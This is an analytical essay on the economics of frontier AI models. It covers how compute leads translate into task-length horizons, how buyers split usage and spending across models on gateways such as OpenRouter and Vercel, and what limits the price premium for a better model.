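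One possible reason the measured effect is so much larger than the theoretical one is that the 90-fold figure comes from a model's average success at predicting text. The skills a software task requires may improve faster than that average.

METR also measures length in human time, whereas the formula counts steps. A task that takes a person ten times as long doesn't necessarily have ten times as many chances for a fatal mistake. The two estimates would agree if it had only about twice as many, but nobody has shown that it does.

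The measured slope may also be too high. Whitfill and colleagues had only two model families and had to infer most of the horizons from benchmark scores. The direct measurements, for Llama on METR's tasks, were less careful than usual. The line also flattens somewhat at the top, and when Whitfill and colleagues let the slope vary, the best fit had it falling as compute grew. That would make extra compute worth less to leading developers than 0.454 suggests.

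A company with more compute can also run more experiments to find better training methods. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of how quickly such research improves methods at OpenAI. On that estimate, doubling all research compute with the same number of staff would eventually lengthen the horizon by about 50%. The company would gain a lead of that size over its rivals only if it kept its discoveries to itself.

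### What METR's horizons can and cannot measure

METR's published horizon estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. An advantage of 11%, or even 37%, would be undetectable in measurements this uncertain.

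METR has since added much longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account that cites the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate is right, having twice a rival's compute is worth between two and a half and seven weeks of progress.

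Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. A long horizon on tasks with checkable answers may therefore be a poor guide to performance on work that requires judgement, even when both would take a person the same time.

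Horizons measured inside AI companies are much shorter than those extrapolated from METR's data. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined data on real research tasks at Google and OpenAI. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

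Part of this difference arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows a particular field might work up to ten times as fast. A constant difference would shorten every AI developer's horizon by the same factor, so their relative positions would not change. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If a given improvement in capability lengthens horizons less on real work than on METR's tasks, the slope of 0.454 overstates the practical value of a compute lead.

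### Mistakes that can be repaired

People often make mistakes and still finish long projects because they notice and correct many of them. The formula covers this case if p is the probability that a step leaves no uncorrected mistake. A model that makes errors on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693.

Repair could make a small lead more valuable. Suppose twice the compute reduces both the number of mistakes and the share that go unnoticed by about 10%. The effective error rate then falls by about 19%, and the horizon lengthens by 24% instead of 11%. The resulting exponent is about halfway between the theoretical figure and the one Whitfill and colleagues measured. If the harness catches the same share of both models' errors, for example by running automated tests, both horizons lengthen but their ratio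 stays the same.

Repeated attempts at a task shrink a lead in reliability. If a user can easily recognise a correct result, a model that succeeds 50% of the time will produce at least one in four independent attempts 94% of the time. A model that succeeds 46% of the time will do so 91% of the time, so it is nearly as good.

Extra attempts help in practice. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven difficult benchmarks with much larger inference budgets than usual. Results improved on every benchmark where they studied the effect of letting models submit repeatedly. Telling models whether an answer was correct helped most on tasks where that feedback could guide further search, but few customers can provide such feedback on their own work. With large budgets, newer models also tended to solve harder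 tasks and solve them more reliably, which a test with a small budget could miss.

Models can also fail at self-correction. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their running total before each turn, some Gemma3 models improved at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the checking filled the space available for text. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

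Persistence can also make results worse. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), the model trained with the longest horizon recovered from failure best. On one simple task, however, it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts and took 23 rounds of work on average, while a model trained with a shorter horizon succeeded in 5 of 8 and took 13. On another, it often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty, so a long run may be a sign that the agent keeps failing.

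*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that recovery increasingly depends on the harness more than on the model's own reliability, although the two are hard to separate. It adds that no theory yet predicts how performance declines with task length. Rivals can match part of what determines the horizon to the extent that they can build or buy equally good harnesses.

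### Is a 50% success rate any use?

Few businesses would give a job to someone who fails half the time. By the formula, a model's horizon at 80% success is about a third of its horizon at 50%, and its horizon at 99% is one sixty-ninth of it. A model that can do a week's work at 50% success could do about 35 minutes of work at 99%.

The ratio between two models' horizons is the same at every success rate s, because ln s cancels out. If one model's horizon is 11% longer than another's at a 50% success rate, it is also 11% longer at 99%. Requiring a higher success rate limits customers to shorter tasks but doesn't change the leader's relative advantage, at least while the formula holds.

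Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on what checking and failure cost. For a programming job worth $800, the model's attempt might cost $20 and a person's check $100. At 50% success, the customer would gain an average of $280 per attempt. If each failure also did $600 of damage, the customer would lose an average of $20 per attempt.

We can learn little about such damage from METR's tasks. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that very few of them penalize mistakes and that all can be scored automatically. An agent described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the system. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person, which can't be undone by running the task again.

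### A fixed list of tasks or ever longer ones

The ability to complete longer tasks is valuable only to someone who has longer tasks to do. *The Power Game* (2026), a draft on competition between AI developers, compares households, which always want the same everyday tasks done, with producers, who can choose how long a task to attempt. The draft is unsigned, but its derivation is short enough to check.

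If λ is the error rate per step, a task of n steps succeeds with probability e^(−λn). For a household with a fixed list of tasks, or a software engineer who checks short stretches of code, the gain from each further reduction in λ shrinks toward zero.

Now suppose that a producer chooses n and that a completed task is worth k × n^a, where k is a constant and a measures how fast value rises with length. The producer wants to maximise

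k × n^a × e^(−λn)

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives a/n = λ, so the best length is n = a/λ. Substituting this back gives a value of

k × (a / (eλ))^a

which is proportional to (1/λ)^a. If value is proportional to length, so that a = 1, halving the error rate doubles the value of the best task every time:

| Error rate per step | Success on a fixed ten-step task | Best length when a = 1 | Expected value of the best task (first row = 1) |
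|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 100 steps | 1 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 200 steps | 2 |
| 0.25% | 97.5% | 400 steps | 4 |
| 0.125% | 98.8% | 800 steps | 8 |

With the 90-fold figure and an error rate of 1%, having twice a rival's compute raises the household's success rate by about one percentage point. The same lead raises the producer's value by 11%, or by 37% on the fit by Whitfill and colleagues. For value to rise in proportion to training compute (a value exponent of 1), *a* would have to be about 6.5 on the first estimate or 2.2 on the second.

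The producer in this model chooses tasks with a success rate of e^(−a), which is only 37% when a = 1, because failure carries no penalty. If each failure instead loses as much value as a success gains, which is more realistic, the producer chooses shorter tasks, with a success rate of about 73%. Halving the error rate still doubles both the best task length and its value, so the gains still compound.

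A more serious weakness is that the draft counts value per task, as if a thousand steps took no more compute than ten. If compute limits the number of steps, the producer should maximise value per step, which is k × n^(a−1) × e^(−λn). With a at or below 1, the producer does best with many short tasks, and the gain from greater reliability levels off as it does for the household. The gain keeps compounding only if a is above 1, meaning that a task twice as long is worth more than twice as much.

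If a person's attention is the scarce resource, it makes more sense to count value per task. A manager who can brief and check ten agents a day gains a great deal if each can work for a week instead of an hour, even if a week's work is worth only forty times as much as an hour's. Sinha and colleagues suggest that task length could measure value because employers often pay people for their time. Hourly pay suggests that a is near 1, where the benefit depends on whether attention or compute is scarcer.

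People can also divide many long projects into shorter tasks and check the results in between. The longer horizon then saves only the time spent checking. It is worth much more when the work can't be divided cleanly, such as when a fault in a large program becomes visible only after hours of investigation.

METR has begun to measure whether AI agents remain worth using as a job gets bigger. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement for the same money, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human experts spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had meaningful ones. Even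 the best agents lost their cost advantage after about 22 hours' worth of expert pay, though the human cost is very uncertain and this is only one task.

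## Do buyers concentrate on the best model?

If most buyers gained a lot from a slightly better model, they would move most of their work to it soon after its release. According to figures published by companies that route customers' requests to AI models, most use goes to models well below the frontier, while most of the money goes to one company that sells models near it.

A routing service, or *gateway*, lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models through a single connection. They can usually switch to a better model by changing one line of code. Gateways measure use in tokens, counting both input and output text.

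### Most use is below the frontier

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. OpenRouter, the leading gateway, offers nearly every model that developers can buy access to. Its customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and programming made up almost half of recent use. The Azure data cover each business customer's daily use of each model from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's customers probably include more established firms, but OpenAI's were the only widely used models it offered at the time. Two of the four authors work for Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

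Demirer and colleagues measured quality with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks into one score. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7. Half of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models scoring 0.44 or less, and 90% went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. They conclude that for many uses the frontier models' extra capability didn't justify their higher prices. They also warn that equal steps on the index may not be equally useful, so the distance between 0.44 and 0.7 doesn't measure how much value these customers gave up.

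Customers chose better models for some kinds of work than for others. The models they chose had an average score of 0.51 in programming and 0.47 in science, but 0.37 in trivia and 0.32 in translation. They also used mostly weaker models for role-play, in which a model acts as a character. Demirer and colleagues describe programming as relying on models close to the frontier, but the average score there was still about 0.2 below the best available.

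Within a single field, buyers often concentrate on one model, but not necessarily the best one. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal rivals score 5,000. On OpenRouter, programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation, where customers used the weakest models, scored nearly 8,000, equivalent to two models splitting the market about 89 to 11. This is likely because a cheap model already translates well enough, so most customers choose the same one.

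Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, three of the four authors, published a later version, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. It uses only OpenRouter data and again finds that no model leads in every use and that demand for intelligence varies widely. A passage quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger* adds that the median score of the tokens in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. The three authors interpret this as firms taking advantage of falling prices to buy better models as well as cheaper ones. Buyers do want more capability, but most of them use models some way behind the frontier.

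### What happens when a better model comes out

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use on OpenRouter around the release of three models between January and April 2025. Use of each new model jumped at once and leveled off within a few weeks. This happened even with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google was not yet known for leading models. Buyers being slow to hear about new models is therefore a poor explanation for how little use the best models get.

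The new models took surprisingly little use from competing models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, but use of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models did not obviously change. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not at the frontier, soon overtook comparable models with no visible fall in their use. Demirer and colleagues later looked at six releases on OpenRouter and found much the same. According to *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech's summary of a workshop where economists discussed this research, demand for a new model rarely comes from a rival company's customers.

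Each company's models may suit different customers, who have no reason to leave when a rival improves a little, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. OpenRouter's daily token count grew about fivefold during the three months that Fradkin studied. In a market growing that fast, a model can lose most of the new customers it would otherwise have won without its use falling. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out the effects of other events, such as a large app joining OpenRouter in the same week.

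Customers may also prefer a model that scores lower on benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on Aider polyglot, a coding benchmark, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% without extended reasoning. Gemini also cost less than half as much per input token. Yet users of Cline and Roo Code, the two coding apps that Fradkin examined, used Claude more. Google's limits on the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro may have reduced its use. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have had strengths that benchmarks miss, a better reputation, or a better fit with particular coding tools. If so, a lead of more than 12 points on a relevant benchmark was not enough to get most of these programmers to choose Gemini.

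Demirer and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude models were the favourites for programming on OpenRouter until August 2025, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. The model that overtook Claude was not more capable, but xAI promoted it as fast and cheap.

### One model or several

In June 2025, slightly more than half of Azure's business customers used only one model, and most of the others put over 90% of their use on one. So at least three quarters of the firms relied almost entirely on a single model. Demirer and colleagues infer that most firms with more than one model were trying out the others, although a substantial share gave a second model at least 15% of their use. But since OpenAI's models dominated what Azure offered, these customers were mostly choosing among one company's products. So although firms rarely divided their work between models, we learn little from this about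 whether they had picked the best one.

Vercel, which hosts web applications and runs its own gateway, reports a very different pattern among heavy users. In its *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), most apps with more than a million requests use 11 or more models, while apps with the fewest requests mostly use one. An earlier Vercel report, *AI Gateway production index*, gives an average of more than 30 models for high-volume workloads. Vercel has an interest in this result because it sells a product for using many models at once, and that product attracts customers who want to do so.

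The two patterns are compatible. A small firm with one application may need only one model, while a large firm can send difficult work to an expensive model and routine work to a cheaper one. The Azure figure counts every firm equally, so it mostly reflects small users. A company selling a slightly better model would care more about large users, because they account for most spending and can give it some of their work without giving it all.

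In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter and found that some early groups of users stay with a model much longer than people who start using it later. They call this the "glass slipper" effect because they believe these users found a model that fitted their needs and had little reason to look further. The researchers work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

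If this explanation is right, buyers might keep using the first model that was good enough for a job even after rivals catch up, so a lead of a few months could bring in revenue for much longer. But early users may also differ from later ones. A company that builds a product around a new model is likely to stay longer than someone who tries it out of curiosity, whether or not the model was first.

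Other evidence suggests that buyers are less loyal. Among Vercel's larger customers, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July 2026, and three in five changed at least a quarter, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The same report covers Claude Fable 5, which a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend three days after its release in June. When the model returned on 1 July, its daily use quickly recovered, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before. The first users had only a few days to become attached to the model, so this is weak evidence about customers who have built a product around one.

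Customers can also switch to another model from the same company. In August, nine in ten teams that had been using Anthropic's Fable 5 cut back, and more of them moved to the company's cheaper Claude Opus 5 than to any other model, according to Vercel figures reported in TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Anthropic kept much of the business because it offered a good alternative.

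### How far use has moved to cheaper models

Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made up 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, down from 45% in August. Aubakirova and colleagues, who had access to OpenRouter's own records, put the share at about a third at the end of 2025. Reports from 2026 describe a large shift towards these models, but some of the headlines go further than the data support.

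In one week of February 2026, the Chinese models among the ten most popular on OpenRouter processed 5.3 trillion tokens, or 44% of the service's total of 12.1 trillion. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* (2026) reported that Chinese models had captured 61% of the global market, but that figure is their share of the tokens processed by those ten models.

By October, Chinese models' share of the tokens processed through OpenRouter had risen to just over half. In the week from 5 to 11 October, they processed 86.7 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens, and US models processed 19 trillion. These numbers come from *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that presents OpenRouter's total as worldwide use. Nearly 40% of the tokens belong to neither group, so the two national totals probably include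 only the most popular models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone processed 41 trillion tokens, about eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked eighth.

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but some Chinese models are closed, and American companies also release open-weight models. The October figures therefore make it likely but not certain that open-weight models process more than half of OpenRouter's tokens. Vercel's figures cover open-weight models directly and show that they reached 56% of tokens on its gateway in August.

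Free models inflate these totals. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* page orders models by tokens processed, regardless of what customers paid. *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超* (一色, 2026), an article by the editor of the Japanese site Deep Insider, lists two free models among the ten most used in the week to 6 September. In late August, a free model from an undisclosed developer reportedly reached first place within days, with 17.5 trillion tokens in a week. Free models attract work that nobody would pay for, so a high rank in tokens may be weak evidence of how much customers value a model.

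The most direct estimate of frontier use comes from Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor. In *Model Release Exhaustion* (2026), he calculates that about 84% of tokens on OpenRouter go to models whose Artificial Analysis score is more than 10% below the best that week. The estimate covers 30 weeks from November 2025 to May 2026 and includes only the popular models that OpenRouter lists by name. Over that period, the share of tokens going to models within 10% of the best fell from about 17.5% to 14.6%.

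In Tunguz's separate figures for the week of 10 August, six models processed about 80% of the tokens in his sample, and the average score, weighted by tokens, was 23% below the best available. The 23% gap depends on the scale of the index, as does his 10% cut-off, but the cut-off would have to be much looser before most tokens counted as frontier use.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work done. An agent that works through many steps repeatedly rereads its growing record of the task, and it uses still more tokens when it fails and retries. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) therefore argues that the price per token is almost no guide to the cost of completing a task. A less reliable model that needs three attempts to do a job may use three times as many tokens as a model that succeeds on the first, so its share of tokens would exaggerate its share of completed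 work.

### Where the money goes

Vercel publishes shares of both tokens and spending, and the two look very different. The June 2026 figures are from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the August figures in the table are from TechCentral.ie.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
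|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11–13% | under 4% | 61% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

(April has a range because Vercel's reports give different values for it.) Open-weight models now process most of the tokens, but they took that share mainly from other cheap models. In April, Google had nearly 40% of the tokens and DeepSeek had less than 1%. By July, DeepSeek had a quarter and Google had 11%. Anthropic's share of spending barely changed.

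In June, Anthropic received 61% of spending for 32% of tokens. Everyone else together received 39% of spending for 68% of tokens. Spending per Anthropic token was therefore

(61 / 32) / (39 / 68) = 3.3

times the average for all other companies. For July, Vercel puts the ratio at 4.4.

Customers use Anthropic's models for different jobs than its rivals' models, so this ratio doesn't measure the premium they pay to do the same job with a better model. Vercel also values every request at list price, so the figures leave out any discounts that large customers negotiate. If Anthropic gives bigger discounts than its rivals, its true share of spending is lower.

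The gap between share of tokens and share of spending is clearest in programming. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens that coding agents used in July, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. In June, Anthropic received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, app generation and back-office agents, where Vercel says mistakes are costly. Google's models processed 57% of the tokens for personal assistants but less than 2% of those for coding agents.

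Vercel's explanation is that customers first decide how good a model a task requires, then look for the cheapest model that qualifies. Buyers with capability thresholds behave this way, so even a small lead can win all the spending on tasks that only the better model does reliably.

Open-weight models began to earn significant money only when they became good enough for harder work, which fits this explanation. Open-weight models' share of spending more than doubled in July, and over 90% of the growth came from Moonshot and Z.ai, which had just released Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Both models are for long tasks with many steps, and both cost at least eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's share of spending barely changed that month, although its volume kept growing.

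Anthropic's large share comes from models at different prices, not just the most expensive one. Fable 5 took 13.2% of all gateway spending in July. In August, after Anthropic had released Opus 5 at roughly half the price, Fable 5 took 4.9% and Opus 5 took 22.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 7.7% of spending in its first 12 days on the gateway in September, twice the share of Claude Fable 5.1, which sells at the same price.

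Within OpenAI's range, though, customers spent most of their money on the top models. From 4 to 16 September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 27% of OpenAI's tokens on the gateway but 71% of the spending. TechCentral.ie reports that Astra made up a third of OpenAI's revenue there within two days, although it costs twice as much per token as Sol. Some customers will pay for an improvement as soon as it appears, but they account for a minority of the tokens.

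A lead on a general capability index does not explain why Anthropic receives so much more spending than OpenAI. In June, Anthropic received 61% of the gateway's spending and OpenAI received 16%. Yet the leading models they released in July, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, score almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic may have a larger lead in coding and agent work than the index reflects, or customers may value its tools, its reputation or the ease of staying with a familiar model.

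### The customers that gateways miss

Gateways handle only a small part of the market. Fradkin estimates that the tokens on OpenRouter were worth a little over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $73 million a year. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that business spending on direct software access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of that year to $8.4 billion by the middle. If this estimate, which Demirer and colleagues cite, is roughly right, OpenRouter accounted for 1 or 2% of the spending.

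The missing customers also differ from those in the data. Gateways appeal most to people who want to compare models and switch between them. A company that has settled on one model and uses it heavily needs a gateway less, and can avoid OpenRouter's fee of about 5% by buying direct. Many such companies may have chosen a frontier model. Fradkin also notes that OpenRouter's figures exclude use of ChatGPT and similar apps, as well as some large coding tools such as Cursor. So the 84% figure probably overstates the share of all AI use that is below the frontier, but nobody has published data that would show by how much.

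Market shares vary widely by source. Langfuse, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, put Anthropic's share of use at 7.3% in its *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025). On OpenRouter, Google and Anthropic together accounted for more than half of all tokens until September 2025. Datadog, another monitoring company, found no clear winner among its customers in *State of AI Engineering* (2026). Their most common model in March 2026 was still GPT-4o, which was almost two years old. But the chief executive of Kong, which sells gateways to large companies, says Anthropic is clearly ahead in Kong's traffic, according to Sacra's *Anthropic Leads Multi-Model Enterprise Stacks*. Most of those companies run five or six models.

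All of these firms profit from customers who use several models or need help managing them, and each reports only on its own customers. AI developers know much more about direct sales, but their research usually covers only their own products, so use is hard to compare between companies.

Consumers are another large group outside the gateways. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* that ChatGPT's market share had fallen below 50% by June 2026. This suggests that consumers are less concentrated on one product, but not that they have moved to a better model. A person may choose an assistant because it is free, familiar or already on their phone.

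Payment records avoid part of the selection problem because they can include customers who buy directly from AI companies. Ramp, which provides company credit cards, uses billing data from 70,000 businesses to estimate which models they use. Willison (2026) lists its figures for spending on Anthropic's models in July. Ramp's customers spent three and a half times as much on Claude Opus 4.8 (28.0%) as on the more expensive Fable 5 (8.0%), although Fable 5 was available for the whole month. The listed shares add up to 63%, so it is unclear what the percentages are of, but that does not affect the comparison.

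## How much more do buyers pay for the best model, and what limits the premium?

Anthropic's large share of spending shows that many customers will pay more for its models even when cheaper ones are available. The most a seller can charge is the price of the next best model plus the extra value its own model gives the customer. Above that price, the customer is better off buying the next best model. A company with a slightly better model can therefore win every customer and still earn very little from being better.

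### The limit on the premium

Suppose a completed task is worth $100 to a customer and a failed one is worth nothing. Company A's model succeeds 92% of the time and company B's 90%, so an attempt is worth $92 on average with A's model and $90 with B's. Each attempt costs either company $0.50 to serve. If B cuts its price to $0.50, A can still charge just under $2.50 and take all the customers. A charges almost five times as much as B but earns only about $2 per attempt above its serving cost, or 2% of what a completed task is worth.

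The limit is higher when mistakes do damage. The extra value of A's model is

(difference in success rate) × (value of a success + damage from a failure)

If one failure costs $10,000, this comes to 0.02 × $10,100, or $202 a task. But at these success rates the average attempt loses money with either model, so A can charge that premium only to a customer who can't skip the task and has no other way to do it.

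| Success rates of B and A | Customer's situation | Average value with B | Average value with A | Most that A can charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 92% | A failure costs nothing | $90 | $92 | $2.50 |
| 90% and 92% | A failure costs $10,000, and the customer can't skip the task | −$910 | −$708 | $202.50 |
| 90% and 92% | A failure costs $10,000, but the customer can skip the task | −$910 | −$708 | No sale |
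| 90% and 92% | A person catches every failure for $50 a task | $40 | $42 | $2.50 |
| 99.0% and 99.2% | A failure costs $10,000, but the customer can skip the task | −$1 | $19.20 | $19.20 |

A $50 check removes nearly all of the premium, so high stakes raise the price of a better model only where checking its work is difficult or expensive. With success rates of 99.0% and 99.2%, only A's model is worth using. The customer's alternative is then not using AI, so A can charge up to the full amount the customer gains from the model.

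### Can customers make up for a weaker model by using more of it?

In the first example, A could charge $2 a task even if B gave its model away, because no number of extra tokens would raise B's success rate. For other work, quantity can more easily make up for lower quality. A customer who wants 10,000 product descriptions may be happy to have a weaker model write 12,000 and discard the worst 2,000.

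Suppose value is exponential in capability q, so that each token does work worth V₀e^(mq), and customers care only about the total amount of work. They then compare models by work per dollar, and A can sell only if

(A's price) / (B's price) ≤ e^(m × (A's capability − B's capability))

The highest price ratio A can sustain depends only on the capability margin. If capability grows with the logarithm of compute, that price ratio equals the compute ratio raised to the value exponent b. With twice B's compute, A can charge 19% more than B if b is 0.25 and 41% more if b is 0.5, whether both models are weak or strong. But when B cuts its price by 90%, A has to cut its own by 90% too.

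The same lead can therefore be worth very different amounts. A task might be worth $1,000 when B's model does it and $1,189 when A's does, which is the gain from twice the compute with b at 0.25. If B charges $0.50, A can charge about $0.59 if more tokens from B can make up the difference, and $189.50 if they can't.

### Buyers who value quality differently

The analysis so far assumes that every customer values the better model equally. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) studies a seller whose customers differ in how much they will pay for each extra unit of quality. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) adds a rival. Two firms with identical products would drive each other's prices down to cost, but if one product is better, both firms can make a profit.

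A simple version shows how they would share the market. Let D be the value of A's lead to the customer who cares about it most, with the other customers spread evenly between zero and D. Both companies have the same serving cost, and they charge x and y above it. A customer chooses A if the lead is worth more to that customer than x − y, so A's share of customers is 1 − (x − y)/D and B's is (x − y)/D. Each company picks its price to maximise its income, given the other's price:

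- A's best choice is x = (D + y)/2.
- B's best choice is y = x/2.

The solution is x = 2D/3 and y = D/3. A gets two thirds of the customers and charges twice as much above cost, so it collects four fifths of all income above serving costs. These shares don't depend on D. If the lead shrinks to a tenth, A still collects four fifths of that income, but the total is a tenth as large. A company can therefore take most of the spending even when its lead and its premium are tiny.

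Open-weight models reduce the premium further. If several companies host an open-weight model as good as B's, competition between them pushes y to zero. A's best price is then D/2 above cost, half the customers choose A, and A's income falls by 44%.

Mussa and Rosen also found that a monopolist keeps the quality of its cheaper products low so that the buyers who value quality most don't settle for them. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*. In their model, competition from open-source models changes both how much computation the leading company provides to each customer and which customers it serves.

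OpenAI's cheaper models do not look deliberately weak. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports OpenAI's own figures, which show GPT-6.2 Sol scoring only half a point below GPT-6 Astra on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. A seller without rivals would hesitate to offer its best customers such a cheap substitute. However, this comparison uses an older Astra model, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day as Sol.

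The prices buyers pay only partly reflect how much is at stake in the work. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Legal mistakes can be expensive, but customers may pay little for legal work because a lawyer checks the output anyway or because the work is mainly sorting documents.

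### Why other costs favour the better model

In the 1960s, the economists Armen Alchian and William Allen pointed out that adding the same charge to two products makes the better one relatively cheaper. Suppose a good apple costs $2 at the orchard and an ordinary one costs $1. Shipping at $1 each raises the prices to $3 and $2, so the good apple now costs 1.5 times as much as the ordinary one instead of twice as much. Distant customers therefore buy a larger proportion of good apples.

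An engineer's time has the same effect as the shipping charge. Suppose an attempt at a programming job uses $1 of tokens with a cheap model or $5 with an expensive one, and briefing the model and checking its work takes $95 of an engineer's time. The totals are then $96 and $100, a difference of about 4%. If the cheap model succeeds 90% of the time, the expensive one needs a success rate of only 93.75% to cost the same per completed job. Without the engineer's time, the expensive model would cost more per completed job even if it always succeeded, as long as the customer can try again after a failure. Aubakirova and colleagues give the same reason for the heavy use of some expensive models on OpenRouter. They say code that saves an hour of a developer's time is worth far more than a few dollars of model use.

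Scarce compute can have the same effect. If a task needs $1 of computation and the developers add fees of $1 for the weaker model and $2 for the better one, the better model costs 50% more. If a shortage raises the cost of computation to $9, the better model costs only 10% more. This holds only if both models need the same amount of computation. A better model that needs much more may become relatively more expensive in a shortage.

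Some customers will apparently pay more to get answers faster from the same model, or Anthropic expects them to. Its Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that costs twice as much for up to 2.5 times the output speed, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

The advantage shrinks as people do less of the work. An agent that works alone overnight may use many tokens and hardly any human time, so tokens again make up most of the cost. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) warns that such heavy use could raise the cost of using AI even as the price per token falls.

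### What the leading models cost

The table gives list prices per million tokens. Most are from November 2026 and come from TecAdmin, which says it took them from the developers' announcements and price pages. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the September price for GPT-6 Luna, and Willison gives the August price for DeepSeek. The last column is calculated assuming three input tokens for every output token.

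| Model | Developer | Input price | Output price | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 | $16.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $40 | $16.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (from 1 December) | Google | $4 | $20 | $8.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | $3 | $15 | $6.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 | $4.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | $1.50 | $7.50 | $3.00 |
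| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | $1.50 | $4.50 | $2.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | DeepSeek | $0.14 | $0.27 | $0.17 |

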